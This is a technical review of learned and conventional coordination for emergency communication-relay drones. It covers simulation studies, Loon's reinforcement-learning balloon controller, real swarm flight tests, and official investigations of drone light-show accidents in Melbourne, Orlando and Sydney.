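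After training, engineers discard the critic and copy the actor onto the drones. In flight, each drone applies the fixed policy to its own observations and any messages it receives from other drones. It usually receives no reward. Its base station can count the phones that connect but not the phones it fails to reach, so the drone cannot detect when the policy is doing badly.

### Five drones with a partial view

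In March 2026 a team from the University of Illinois and Boeing tested how well this works when drones observe little and can talk only to their neighbours. Fan, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative UAV Deployment*, put five drones and ten moving ground nodes in a square 100 metres across. Each run lasts 200 steps of a tenth of a second. A node counts as covered if at least one drone is within a set radius, and the team's reward is

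r = λ₁ × (share of nodes covered) − λ₂ × (average distance from a node to its nearest drone ÷ coverage radius).

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative weights of the reward terms. Without the distance term, a drone would get no reward for approaching an uncovered node until it came into range.

The simulator also keeps a communication graph showing which drones can exchange messages, and updates it as they move. It computes the signal-to-noise ratio for every pair from their distance and a random loss, using a model that other researchers built from measurements of 60-gigahertz links between drones. Two drones are neighbours if the signal is at least ten times as strong as the noise.

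A drone may have two nodes in range or eight, but its network needs an input of fixed size. The researchers solve this with attention, a kind of weighted average. The network turns the drone's own state into a list of numbers called a query, q, and turns each observed node into a key, k, and a value, v. The weight on node l is

αₗ = exp(q·kₗ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d),

where d is the length of the keys and the sum runs over all the observed nodes. Adding up the values in these proportions gives a summary of fixed length. Training determines which nodes get large weights. Each drone then sends its neighbours a message of 64 numbers and applies attention a second time, to their messages and its own summary. In this way a node that one drone can't observe can still affect where it flies.

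The team trained the policy for two million steps, repeated the training with three random seeds and tested it over 50 runs. The table gives the share of nodes covered by five drones. In all learned cases, only drones with a good enough link could exchange messages.

| Method | Drones observe every node | Drones observe nearby nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| MAPPO baseline | 0.77 | 0.68 |
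| Design without messages | – | 0.65 |
| Design without attention to nodes | – | 0.63 |
| Offline optimum | 0.84 | – |

The drones cover 76% of nodes, compared with 68% under MAPPO, a relative gain of about 12%. The difference is probably real, since results varied by about 2 percentage points between seeds, though three seeds are few. The design helps drones cope with missing information, so there is no gain when every drone can observe everything. The advantage also disappears without messages.

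To compute the offline optimum, the researchers chose a set of candidate positions and used a mixed-integer solver to pick the best ones for a snapshot of the scene. The policy achieves 90% of that coverage with much less information, which is a good result. But the solver was given every node's location, so the comparison doesn't show how a conventional controller would do with the same partial view as the policy. Fan and colleagues say the solver is too slow to use in flight, but they report no solving times, and five drones with ten nodes is a small problem.

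The reward also gives a drone full credit for the nodes beneath it even when the drone is out of contact with all the others, which matters for emergency calls. The simulation has no backhaul.

In *WONDER*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do include backhaul. In their simulator, the only link to the core network is a gateway at the edge of the area, and every drone must be able to reach it, directly or through other drones. They built 62 city districts, each 700 metres across, from the real geometry of places such as Hong Kong and New York, and traced how radio waves travel between the buildings. In the 11 districts kept for testing, all the drones stayed connected. The method had the best combined score of the seven methods compared, and its coverage was 0.162 higher than that of STACCA, an earlier learned method. Drones can't measure reception on the ground, so a second neural network predicts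 it from a three-dimensional map of the buildings, which would be partly wrong after an earthquake.

### Changing goals, jammers and hard limits

Communication needs in a disaster area change over days, as people move to shelters and want more data. Qiu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Plasticity-Enhanced Multi-Agent Mixture of Experts for Dynamic Objective Adaptation*, simulated this with three drones and 20 users in a square kilometre. Demand cycled from low to medium to high, and the drones had to infer each change from how users behaved. A network trained for a long time on one goal can lose its ability to learn another, because many of its units stop responding. To prevent this, the researchers split the policy into three small "expert" networks, with a router selecting one at each step, and added a little random noise to the experts after every change of goal.

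Compared with the best of three other network designs, the proposed design earned 26.3% more reward, served 12.8% more users and had about 75% fewer collisions. All the designs used MAPPO with a single random seed each, and the figures come from the training runs themselves. A bigger problem is that after a change of goal, the method needs a warm-up of 80 training rounds, each with 2,048 steps of one simulated minute, which adds up to almost four months of simulated flying. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can retrain the network well, which is useful between disasters, but it provides little evidence about a fleet whose mission changes during one.

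The five drones relaying for army vehicles also faced two jammers. Early in training, the policy kept the drones away from the jammers. Later it moved them closer again, which increased interference but brought them nearer to the vehicles, although nobody had programmed this behaviour. Deliberate jamming is unlikely after a flood, but a surviving mast transmitting on the same channel could cause a similar problem.

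The size of the benefit is unclear. Nguyen and colleagues report about 50% more data throughput than hand-written rules in their abstract, but a gain of more than 150% in their results section. Both figures come from one training run. The rules were also weak. The main one sends each drone towards the closest vehicle pair and pushes drones apart if they get too close, so two drones can pick the same pair and leave another pair unserved. An ordinary program could avoid this by checking all 120 ways to give five drones one pair each, which would be almost instant.

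Sun and colleagues use masks to enforce rules that a policy must never break, because a penalty in the reward only discourages a bad action. Before the policy assigns a radio channel, software removes every forbidden option and rescales the probabilities of the rest, somewhat as a monitor can override a policy in flight. The masks cover channels but not the required minimum separation of 25 metres between drones, and the reward contains no penalty for flying closer.

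Their three drones served nine users in a square 1.5 kilometres across and used 25% less energy than drones controlled by an ordinary form of PPO. However, that baseline had hardly learned anything, since its average return was 2.82, against 2.80 for an untrained policy. Fairness between users, on a scale where 1 means equal data rates, was 0.9888 for the new method and 0.9808 for the untrained policy. Three drones with three channels each can serve exactly nine users, so the masks probably account for most of the fairness.

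### More drones, and drones that read

A chain of five relays with two spares needs seven aircraft, and learned coordination may already work poorly at that size. Persson, Lidman and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms*, tested one to nine drones on delivering a single message to a distant base station, a task that suits a valley with no network. The drones are usually too far apart to form a chain, so they carry the message part of the way and pass it to one another.

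The researchers, mostly from Saab and the Swedish Defence Research Agency, also wrote a planner by hand. It fixes the order in which drones can receive the message, then uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, to choose which ones take part. They ran the planner and the learned policies from 10,000 starting positions, using a score that rises with delivery and falls with movement. Policies trained with the MAPPO algorithm scored about the same as the planner with one, three and five drones, slightly lower with seven and clearly lower with nine, though they usually delivered the message faster with up to seven. A second algorithm, MADDPG, did much worse with seven and nine. Luck seems to have affected the nine-drone results, so more training runs might improve them. But every drone had perfect information, which should have made learning easier.

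MADDPG performed best with an input format that did not mark which positions belonged to the base stations. The researchers had found this format by accident, which suggests that this work involves a lot of trial and error.

Language models coordinate drones differently, because they learn from text before deployment and choose actions by reading a description of the situation. In *Managing Context and Communication in Distributed Agentic UAV Swarms*, Iannoli, Trotta and colleagues (2026) gave each of ten simulated drones its own model and had them search an area of 200 by 400 metres for 5, 10 or 20 moving survivors. They ran each version 20 times. When the drones forwarded every message in full, they completed 70 to 85% of missions. When each drone's model decided what to forward, they completed none, because the drones were so occupied with these decisions that most were not ready to start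 the search. When a fixed formula forwarded only new information, they completed every mission.

In the missions that failed under full forwarding, the drones generally reached the last phase, but some never landed or never switched off their motors. An ordinary program with no language model also completed every mission, but it counted too many survivors because people wandered from one drone's strip into another's and the program could not recognise them. The language model was useful for that recognition, but conventional code did as well or better at flying the search pattern and deciding which messages to send.

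### The town and the hamlet

A policy can maximize its reward and still leave people without service. Suppose three drones can each serve 350 phones, and there are 900 phones in a town and 60 in a hamlet up the valley. The last column uses natural logarithms.

| Drones over town | Drones over hamlet | Phones served | log(1 + town) + log(1 + hamlet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 900 | 6.80 |
| 2 | 1 | 700 + 60 = 760 | 10.66 |
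| 1 | 2 | 350 + 60 = 410 | 9.97 |

If the reward is the number of phones served, all three drones go to the town and the hamlet gets nothing. Better training won't help, because it makes the policy choose this placement more reliably. Rewarding the sum of the logarithms of the phones served in each place reverses the choice. A logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the first phones in a place count for much more than the last ones.

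Sending a drone to the hamlet gives 60 people service but takes it away from 200 in the town. Many people would also think the logarithm favors small places too strongly, since even if the hamlet had a single phone, the score for sending a drone there would be 7.25, still above 6.80. The result also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. If the hamlet counts as part of the town, the drones again leave it without service.

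A fairness index doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Sun and colleagues use Jain's index, (Σx)² ÷ (K Σx²), where x is each user's share of the data and K is the number of users. If n users get equal service and the others get none, the index is n/K. Leaving the whole hamlet cut off then scores 900/960, or 0.94, while serving it scores 760/960, or 0.79. The index favors serving the hamlet more if it covers a long mission, because a drone that visits later can still even out the totals.

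Published simulations rarely require this choice. In *Centralized PPO-Based DRL for Multi-UAV-BS Positioning*, Akhtarshenas, Rico Ibáñez and colleagues (2026) aim for fairness but put the same number of users in every cluster. Qiu and colleagues instead chose a reward that favors heavy users. Serving a user who needs two megabits per second earns 20 points, and serving one who needs half a megabit earns five. Each drone also admits the heaviest users first, so someone who only wants to make a phone call would come last.

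In Guangxi, demand jumped when the signal appeared and then fell, which suggests another option, rewarding the drones for each person's first successful call. They would stay over the town while hundreds of people were still waiting, and after that it would be worthwhile to send one up the valley. But a second call would earn nothing, even in an emergency. Whoever writes the reward makes these choices months before the disaster, probably without knowing that the hamlet exists.

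### How learned teams go wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and conditions in use. A neural network produces an action even when the input is unfamiliar, normally without any warning. Most of these studies can't measure the effect of distribution shift because the researchers trained and tested in the same simulator. Huang and colleagues did test on districts that were new to the policy, but these were also dense city centres, quite unlike a flooded farming valley. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their phases always come in the same order and leave unseen conditions for future work. Flights with real aircraft provide better evidence.

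Messages between drones can also be lost. In the Illinois and Boeing simulation, removing all messages for the whole run lowered coverage from 0.76 to 0.65. The share of covered nodes with more than one drone in range rose from 0.12 to 0.19, so the drones were duplicating more of one another's coverage. In the other runs, links came and went as the drones moved, but any message that got through arrived without delay. In a storm, a drone might have to act on a neighbour's position from several seconds ago, which the researchers did not test. The Valencia team led by Akhtarshenas has one central drone direct all the others and assumes that its links are perfect, so the simulation leaves out lost links, the most obvious way for that arrangement to fail.

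Drones break down too, and their replacements may behave differently. Qiu and colleagues point out that agents that train together can settle early on habits that suit their particular teammates. If one drone always takes the north side, the others may never learn to cover it. A single replacement drone running a newer version of the policy could cause similar trouble. Fan and colleagues varied the size of the team, but only between runs. Their study did not test the loss of a drone in mid-flight, and neither did the studies of jamming, masks, changing goals and message delivery. This is a serious omission, because the best argument for coordination is that a spare can fill any gap in a chain of relays.

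The last difficulty is working out how much each drone contributed to the team's result. Suppose five drones move and coverage improves. The advantage in the training loop is one number for the whole team, so the actions of a drone that wandered off are reinforced as much as those of the drone that found the uncovered users. These errors average out over enough trials, but larger teams need more trials. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add an individual reward for the data that each drone carries. This makes learning easier, though it could lead drones to compete for busy users. Anyone investigating a failure would also struggle to trace it to one drone, since each drone's action might look sensible given what it had observed.

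Moves that would each help on their own can also do harm when made together. Under the logarithmic reward, if one of the three drones over the town moves to the hamlet, the score rises from 6.80 to 10.66. If all three move at once, the town loses its service and the score drops to 4.11. Huang and colleagues avoid this by having the drones commit to one route at a time and re-evaluate the remaining options after each commitment. This takes several rounds of messages, so the method depends on the links that a disaster is likely to disrupt.

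### What the simulators leave out

The simulated areas are much smaller than the roughly 13 square kilometres that one E40H covered in Guangxi. The five drones in the Illinois and Boeing study share 0.01 square kilometres, and the largest simulated area, a 1.5-kilometre square, would fit inside a single E40H's coverage. A dense city may need several drones in such a space because buildings block signals and one base station can't carry all the traffic. In open country, the hard problem is covering a whole county with a few aircraft.

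The runs are also short, lasting 20 seconds for Fan and colleagues, one minute for Sun and colleagues and 32 minutes for Qiu and colleagues. In the two shorter runs, no drone has to leave to recharge. Qiu and colleagues do include a battery, but its capacity never declines with age, and the energy drain depends only on the drone's own speed, so flying into a headwind uses no extra energy. The language-model drones fly in clear, stable weather, without the rain that hampered the crews in Guangxi.

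Most of the simulated terrain is flat. Sun and colleagues add two patches where obstacles weaken the signal, and the WONDER simulator has buildings, but no drone has to get a signal over a ridge. The users are points on a map that have service as soon as the signal is good enough, whereas real phones have to find the temporary network and register with it, and many will be indoors or have dead batteries. None of the six studies in the table below includes a rescue helicopter or counts emergency calls.

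The table shows how learned or language-model coordination compared with conventional methods in each of the six.

| Study | Drones | Conventional comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 3 or 5 | Offline optimum with full information | 0.76 against 0.84 with five drones |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 5 | Simple hand-written rules | At least 50% more throughput |
| Qiu and colleagues | 3 | None | – |
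| Sun and colleagues | 3 | None | – |
| Persson and colleagues | 1 to 9 | Shortest-path planner | Similar up to 5 drones, worse at 7 and 9 |
| Iannoli and colleagues | 10 | Fixed program without cooperation | Both completed every mission; language models counted better |

Learning most clearly outperforms the conventional method where that method is weakest. Persson and colleagues noticed similarly weak comparisons in related work, where researchers mostly compared a new learning method with the original version of the same method. The Valencia study, for example, describes placement by integer programming, by clustering and along a spiral, but tests its policy only against two other reinforcement-learning algorithms.

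A more useful baseline would be an optimiser that recalculates every few seconds, like Choi and Li's fleet-sizing program. It would need to work with the same partial observations and unreliable links as the trained policy, on a computer small enough for a drone to carry. If the policy still served more people under those conditions, particularly after the swarm lost a drone, there would be a good case for using it.

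## Learned controllers tested in real flight

Loon, a sister company of Google that closed in 2021, used a learned controller to steer balloons that carried phone service. Flights of drone groups under learned controllers are newer and much smaller, typically with two to six drones avoiding obstacles in a hall or a small wood.

### Balloons that steered by the wind

A Loon balloon in the stratosphere could only rise, descend or stay at the same height. Winds blow in different directions at different heights, so it steered by moving to a height where the wind would carry it the right way. Its task was to stay within 50 kilometres of a chosen place so that people there kept their signal. Its instruments measured the wind only where it was and where it had just been. *How to Drive a Balloon* explains that a statistical model estimated the wind elsewhere from weather forecasts and the readings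 of nearby balloons. Steering also used solar energy that the radio equipment needed.

Loon's engineers had spent years tuning a conventional controller, StationSeeker, by hand. In *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Salvatore Candido, then Loon's chief technology officer, describes how Loon and a Google team in Montréal trained a replacement. They simulated tens of millions of flight hours and used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the controller estimates how much reward will follow each possible action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The reward halved for every 100 kilometres the balloon strayed. Wind data from the stratosphere are sparse, and Cosmos' *AI makes its mark in the stratosphere* reports that the researchers filled the gaps by adding random variation.

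In July 2019 Loon flew one balloon under the trained network over Peru and another nearby under StationSeeker. The network kept its balloon closer to a device on the ground that measured the phone signal. Chance differences in wind could explain a result from only two balloons, so Loon then ran a 39-day test at one location over the equatorial Pacific. The network steered balloons there for nearly 3,000 flight hours, averaging about three at a time. They stayed within service range 7% more often than balloons under StationSeeker and used about 4 watts less power. If the 7% means percentage points, each balloon spent about an extra hour and forty minutes per day in range.

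AI Business reports a bigger improvement, from 40.5% of the time in range to 55.1%, but those figures are probably averages over simulated flights. The gain over the Pacific was about half as large. The difference isn't a reliable measure of the simulator's errors, because Loon deliberately chose a place where StationSeeker was known to do very well, which left less room for improvement. Oxford atmospheric physicist Scott Osprey cautioned in the Cosmos article that the winds there were also steady, which probably helped.

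StationSeeker steered the balloon quickly towards the target, often overshot and had to bring it back. The network instead let the balloon drift within the 50-kilometre circle and saved power for when the balloon left the circle.

The balloons' safety depended little on either controller. A balloon of this type floats at a steady height even if nobody steers it, so a bad decision normally let it drift away from the people it served. Loon also added a separate safety layer to keep the learned controller's commands within safe limits. The phone service, however, depended directly on the learned controller's decisions and on the link that carried them, since the controller ran in a data centre and made decisions minute by minute.

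Loon then moved the network into normal operation. Candido reports that this went quickly and improved performance on almost every measure, but the record in daily service is short because the company closed the following year. Loon's team published its flight data, and Google researchers later released an open simulator of the task. *The Balloon Learning Environment* (Greaves and Castro, 2022) describes the simulator.

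Loon is good evidence that a neural network trained in simulated weather can hold an aircraft in position for weeks. It is much weaker evidence for learned coordination, because every balloon in the Pacific test had the same target. Candido lists coordinating a constellation of balloons among the remaining challenges.

### Learned flight in groups

The most informative recent flights of a learned swarm come from Ulsan, South Korea. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs*, Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026) flew five small quadrotors (drones with four propellers) that exchanged no messages. Only one drone, the leader, was given the destination, and it followed a hand-written planner. The other four had no information about which drone was the leader. Each of these followers carried a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances all around it, and used a trained network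 to turn the readings into a velocity. Training had rewarded the network for keeping the drone near its neighbours without crowding them and clear of obstacles.

In simulation, a leader and four followers all reached the destination without a collision in 97% of runs among pillars at least 5 metres apart, and in 72% of runs in a realistic forest. Three methods using hand-written rules succeeded in 5% to 31% of runs in the same forest. This is one of the clearer cases of learning outperforming conventional control, because two of those methods had already flown on real drones, although Choi and colleagues tuned all three themselves. Larger flocks did worse here too. With ten followers, success among the pillars fell to 46%, largely because the wider flock barely fitted through the gaps.

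The team then made one real flight in each of five settings, two indoors and three outdoors, including a patch of low forest. No drone hit anything. But a swarm that succeeded only 72% of the time would still complete five flights in a row with a probability of

0.72⁵ ≈ 0.19,

so the flights can't show that reality was kinder than the simulated forest. The closest pair of drones averaged 1.3 to 1.6 metres apart, and the lidar could not reliably detect a neighbour beyond 10 metres. Relays over a valley might be kilometres apart and would have to learn one another's positions by radio.

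Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Newton's Laws*, flew six drones through narrow gates and past moving obstacles, each with a depth camera and a $21 computer. The drones waited for one another and followed in turn without being programmed to. The researchers trained the network in a simulator that let the training program calculate directly how a small change in the network would alter the flight, instead of relying on trial and error.

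The headline success rate of 90% is for single drones. If six drones each had an independent 90% chance of getting through, all six would do so only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). *LEARN* (2025), on learned navigation for several quadrotors, distinguishes the share of drones that arrive safely from the share of runs in which every drone does. The second measure is more relevant to a chain of relays.

The longest run of successes is in *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* (2026). Two drones built a shared map of obstacles and completed all ten flights on each of five indoor courses. Even with no failures in 50 flights, the true failure rate could be up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. The count also excludes trials made before the researchers retrained the policy for real conditions and repaired the mapping software. In early trials,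 old obstacles never faded from the shared map, which gradually filled up. A better policy would not have prevented this fault, because it was in ordinary code.

### Swarms that follow hand-written rules

Drones can do most of this without learning. In *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), each drone repeatedly samples possible manoeuvres and chooses between them using a formula that limits the risk of collision. Indoors, two groups of six small quadrotors crossed paths. Outdoors, four larger ones flew in a triangle, 2 metres apart, through a gate while other drones flew back and forth on both sides of it. None of the four collided, and they located themselves with their own lidar, as the Ulsan drones did.

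*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025) describes a flock that flew outdoors near Bordeaux, inside a virtual circle 50 metres across, under rules modelled on animal groups. In some flights, an extra drone acted as an intruder. A separate commercial control system handled take-off, landing and the outer boundary. Choi and colleagues list several other examples, including four drones that crossed a natural forest without exchanging messages and a swarm that flew through trees by sharing planned routes. One earlier outdoor flock is a mixed case, because its designers used an evolutionary search to optimise how the drones flocked.

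Duque and Strasser (2024), in *Drone-hosted autonomous radio mesh activity*, report that a small swarm of drones with radios extended a military network across a sprawling urban area. This is the flown project closest to emergency relaying, and it also seems to belong here, though they call its swarming biologically inspired, which usually means hand-written rules rather than a learned controller.

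| Flights | Drones | Place | What the network learned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 5 | Indoors and outdoors | How followers move | 5 flights, no collisions |
| Zhang and colleagues | 6 | Indoors and outdoors | Steering from camera images | Passed gates and moving obstacles |
| *Shared Voxel-Map-Based Cooperative Indoor UAV Guidance with a Multi-Agent Soft Actor-Critic Controller* | 2 | Indoors | Guidance through obstacles | 50 of 50 after retraining |
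| *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* | 12 and 4 | Indoors and outdoors | Nothing | No collisions outdoors |
| *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* | A flock | Outdoors | Nothing | Flocked within a 50-metre circle |

Conventional software also handled many of the tasks in flights with learned controllers. In Ulsan, it planned the leader's route, estimated each drone's position, tracked neighbouring drones and ran the motors, while the network set only the followers' velocities.

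### What changes between the simulator and the air

A policy that works in real flight can still behave differently than it did in simulation. The five Ulsan drones flew in a looser flock in the real flights, where the outermost drone averaged 2.3 to 2.9 metres from the centre, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 metres in simulation. The obstacles were also different, so simulator error doesn't explain the whole gap. In *ASTER* (2026), a quadrotor carrying a hanging load took 1.34 seconds to fly a loop that took 0.98 seconds in simulation, 37% longer. Over two loops the difference was only 9%, and top speeds matched to within 6%.

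A policy can also score well in simulation and still fail in real flight. Two policies in *ClearNav* (2026) succeeded in 97.1% and 90.3% of simulated runs. On a real course with four obstacles, the first got through, but the second flew too wide and either grazed the safety nets or crashed into them. Simulation was a better guide in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026), where the simulator correctly predicted that clutter would cause trouble. A single drone completed five of five flights in one arena, five of six in another and four of six in the most crowded.

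Researchers most often address the gap between simulation and real flight by varying the simulated conditions during training, so that real conditions are like one more variation. Loon varied the winds, and Zhang and colleagues varied the size and position of obstacles. The Ulsan team added sensor errors and delays based on measurements of their own hardware. In *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy flew a real drone of over 7 kilograms outdoors after training on a simulated one of 0.7 kilograms, whose dynamics were varied by only 10% either way. That variation can't fully explain the result, since ten times the weight is far outside the training range. Conventional control software underneath the policy may have compensated for much of the difference.

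*Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a drone that rights itself after a fall and found that a conventional low-level controller compensated for part of the mismatch between the simulated and the real aircraft. The largest remaining difference was in how far the drone drifted. The researchers traced it mainly to a sensor that estimates movement from images of the ground and becomes unreliable in some conditions. Although a good autopilot can correct for an aircraft's sluggish response, it can't correct a wrong measurement that it also relies on.

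Fine-tuning, or further training on data from real flights, can address both problems. The two drones with the shared map needed it because the policy from simulation was less stable with real sensors and motors. *AutoFly* (2026) gives figures for a single drone that flies by camera and written instructions. Trained on 1,000 real examples alone, it succeeded in 10% of indoor trials. Adding 5,000 simulated examples raised this to 25%, and adding 10,000 raised it to 60%. The drone therefore still needed simulated data alongside the real data, and the best version collided in 30% of trials indoors and 35% outdoors.

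Fine-tuning would be awkward for a relay fleet. There would be no flight data from a valley that had just flooded, so the data would have to come from drills elsewhere. Fine-tuning also needs the correct action labelled in each situation. A standard route-finding program did this for the two drones. The obvious choice for base stations is an optimiser, but if it runs fast enough in flight, the fleet could use it directly instead of a learned controller.

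### Flying for a better signal

Radio reception is harder to simulate than physical obstacles. In *ASCEND*, Yoo, Suh and colleagues (2025) attached a smartphone to a drone in South Korea and measured its connection to ordinary phone masts at heights from 20 to 90 metres. The best height was about 25 metres at one location and 40 at another, while a third had two peaks, at 35 and 90. They also flew four short routes more than 50 times each. The signal on the same route varied widely from flight to flight, so an earlier survey is a poor guide to where a drone should hover.

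One controller learns during the flight, with no training beforehand. The drone follows a fixed route on the map while Q-learning picks the height at each waypoint from recent signal readings. In experiments at three outdoor sites, performance improved by 18 to 23%. This is the nearest outdoor example of learned positioning for signal quality, which matters for a relay that needs a good link to a surviving mast. However, it involves only one drone, and that drone is a user of the network. Unlike a flying base station, it can measure the reception it is trying to improve.

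Researchers can compare simulated and real radio at AERPAW, a test site for radio-equipped drones in Raleigh, North Carolina. Hossen, Dickerson and colleagues (2026), in *Collection*, describe a student contest there in which one drone had 500 seconds to download data from four base stations. The teams first ran their code in a digital twin, a simulator of the site that modelled the direct signal and its reflection off the ground but no other fluctuations and no hardware faults. Eleven teams then flew the same code outdoors three times each. The real signals fluctuated much more than the simulated ones, and a high score in the twin did not guarantee a good overall result.

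The contest is better evidence about simulators than about learned policies, because teams could use any method. Sadique, Khan and Ibrahim (2025), in *UAV-aided Fast Data Collection via Machine Learning Using AERPAW's Digital Twin*, describe their method as machine learning. It chooses waypoints by grouping points on the map into clusters, and they tested it only in the twin. *Resilient UAV Data Mule via Adaptive Sensor Association under Timing Constraints* (2026) tested a hand-written rule for the same task in simulation, the twin and real flights. *Quantifying the Reality Gap for RL-Based UAV Placement at mmWave and Sub-THz* (Almohamad, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied learned relay placement, but compared simulators only with one another.

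### Minutes of flight and days of service

Most published drone flights under learned control are very short. In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2025), one drone made 20 outdoor flights, five of them in dense woodland, and flew for a total of 4 minutes and 55 seconds without a crash. If crashes occur at random, a policy that crashes every 100 seconds on average would still have about a 5% chance of flying that long without crashing.

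A drone hovering over a village has fewer branches to hit, so its crash rate should be far lower, but it needs far more evidence of reliability. Keeping one position covered for a week takes 168 hours of flight. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails less than once in that time on average, a team would need about 500 hours of flight without a failure, or roughly three weeks of coverage. Field trials take so much time and organisation that *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects* (2025) reports only two real flights of its search policy.

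Long operation also reveals faults that short flights miss. The shared map filled up only as old data accumulated, so a half-minute flight might not have shown the problem. A relay fleet working for a week would also have to cope with radio conditions that change whenever a repair crew switches a mast back on.

Loon's experience is more relevant to communications drones than the obstacle courses are, even though a balloon is a very different aircraft. Its controller made slow decisions about position, engineers measured its success in hours within range, and its mistakes usually reduced coverage. Engineers could run the same kind of trial on a drone policy that only sends waypoints to a conventional autopilot. They would alternate it with a conventional controller over the same ground for several weeks and count the calls that get through. A trial with one drone would not test coordination.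 No learned policy in these flights divided phone users among several drones or filled the gap when one of them failed.

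## Investigations of accidents with many drones

Light shows are the main civil operation in which one crew flies hundreds of drones at once, and some have failed badly enough for official bodies to investigate. Each drone in a show follows a timed series of positions that a designer programmed beforehand, not a learned policy. The drones do not react to one another, although investigators call the fleets swarms. The accidents are still relevant to a learned relay fleet because most began with something the drones shared, such as the wind, a settings file or the crew.

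### Wind over Melbourne

On 14 July 2023, an Australian company launched 500 drones from a wharf at Docklands, in Melbourne, for a show before a football match. Within three minutes, most of them were in the harbour. The company lost 427 drones, of which divers recovered 236. Nobody was hurt. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the drones met wind at more than twice their limit, and the crew did not know that their screen showed the wind speed.

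Each drone weighed 725 grams and could fly in wind of up to 8 metres per second. The drones came within about 1.5 metres of one another and had no sensors to avoid a collision, so each had to be in the right place at the right time.

A boat's mast stood in the way of the planned route, so the pilot in command had to move the show in the software. He or she had never done this before and needed help by phone from a colleague. The change took 18 of the last 30 minutes of preparation, though someone familiar with the task could have made it in about five. The copilot was the company's chief pilot but had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot in command also took over some of the copilot's work and dealt with the client.

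Thirteen minutes before launch, the wind on the ground was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that nobody had measured it at the altitude of the show. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. The harbour authority had closed the water for only 15 minutes, and the company's new chief executive had come to watch. The pilot answered "terrified" to the last checklist item, which was about the pilot's confidence, and the crew launched the drones at 18:30.

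Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were reporting errors. The fleet still moved out over the water as programmed, and over the next 40 seconds the wind rose from 8.3 to 18.5 metres per second. Drones in the upper layers fell into those below. The pilot ordered the whole fleet to hold position but had not selected any drones on the screen, so the command only went through on the second attempt, five seconds later. By then the wind was too strong for the motors to hold position, and most of the drones sank slowly into the harbour while the screen still showed them as holding.

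The wind reading was in the top right corner of that screen. The software calculated it from how far the drones were leaning and how fast their motors were turning. A software update had added the reading a few months earlier, and the company gave no formal training on the update. No alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The company's wind plan also allowed the crew to send up a single drone to test the conditions, but their checklists did not mention this option.

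The company now requires two approved pilots at every show, test flights to measure the wind at height, several points in the launch sequence where the crew can stop, and fewer interruptions before the show. The ATSB also recommended that the company make sure all its pilots understand future software changes, and that the manufacturer, Damoda, add a wind alarm. Damoda said this was technically possible but did not commit to adding one.

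A British operator had already had the same problem at London's New Year display in 2022, when several of 400 drones were briefly out of position and two fell into an area that the organisers had kept clear. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) thought a gust had probably caused this. The AAIB's *UVify IFO 1 and UVify IFO 2* (2023), published three months before the Docklands show, notes that the operator was looking for a way to measure wind inside the display area as well as on the ground.

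### A missing file in Orlando

Drones collided in light wind during a Christmas show at Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, and one hit a boy in the face and chest. ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida* reports that the boy was seven and needed surgery, and that thousands of people were watching.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the collisions to a file of final flight paths that the crew had not sent to the drones. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, about five of the 500 drones at first did not accept the launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi, got all 500 onto the network about five minutes before the show and restarted the fleet. They removed two drones that still showed faults. The other 498 showed green status lights even though the file was missing, so the lights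 evidently did not cover it.

The drones rose unevenly, then shifted position and collided as they moved to form the first picture. About 48 came down. The operator, Sky Elements, recovered roughly 42, police recovered one, and five probably fell into the lake. The pilot let the remaining drones finish the show, judging that pausing it and bringing them back would put the audience at greater risk.

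Two more errors had reduced the safety margin. The show's position was rotated by 7°, which brought the outer virtual boundary too close to the audience. A rotation of that size moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. The crew had also set the boundary at 5 metres instead of the company's usual 1 metre. Sky Elements proposed allowing more time on site, training its pilots further and having the chief pilot or a deputy verify every step before a show. The NTSB's findings are preliminary.

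### One cause, many aircraft

On 25 May 2026, 89 of 1,000 drones came down during a show in Sydney. Six of them landed on boardwalks and a bridge (Cove, *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash sends drones falling*). The operator, Skymagic, said in a statement that an anomaly had made the drones' positions less accurate and triggered failsafe landings (Australian Aviation, *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*). The ATSB (2026) lists no injuries and classes the accident partly as a data-link problem. It expected to finish its investigation by the end of the year.

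The table adds two more British cases, one at a test near Bath (AAIB's *Uvify Ifo*, 2024) and one at a show in Durham (AAIB's *Uvify IFO*, 2025). The British accounts rely largely on a form the pilot filled in, and the AAIB (2025) warns that it cannot guarantee the accuracy of such information.

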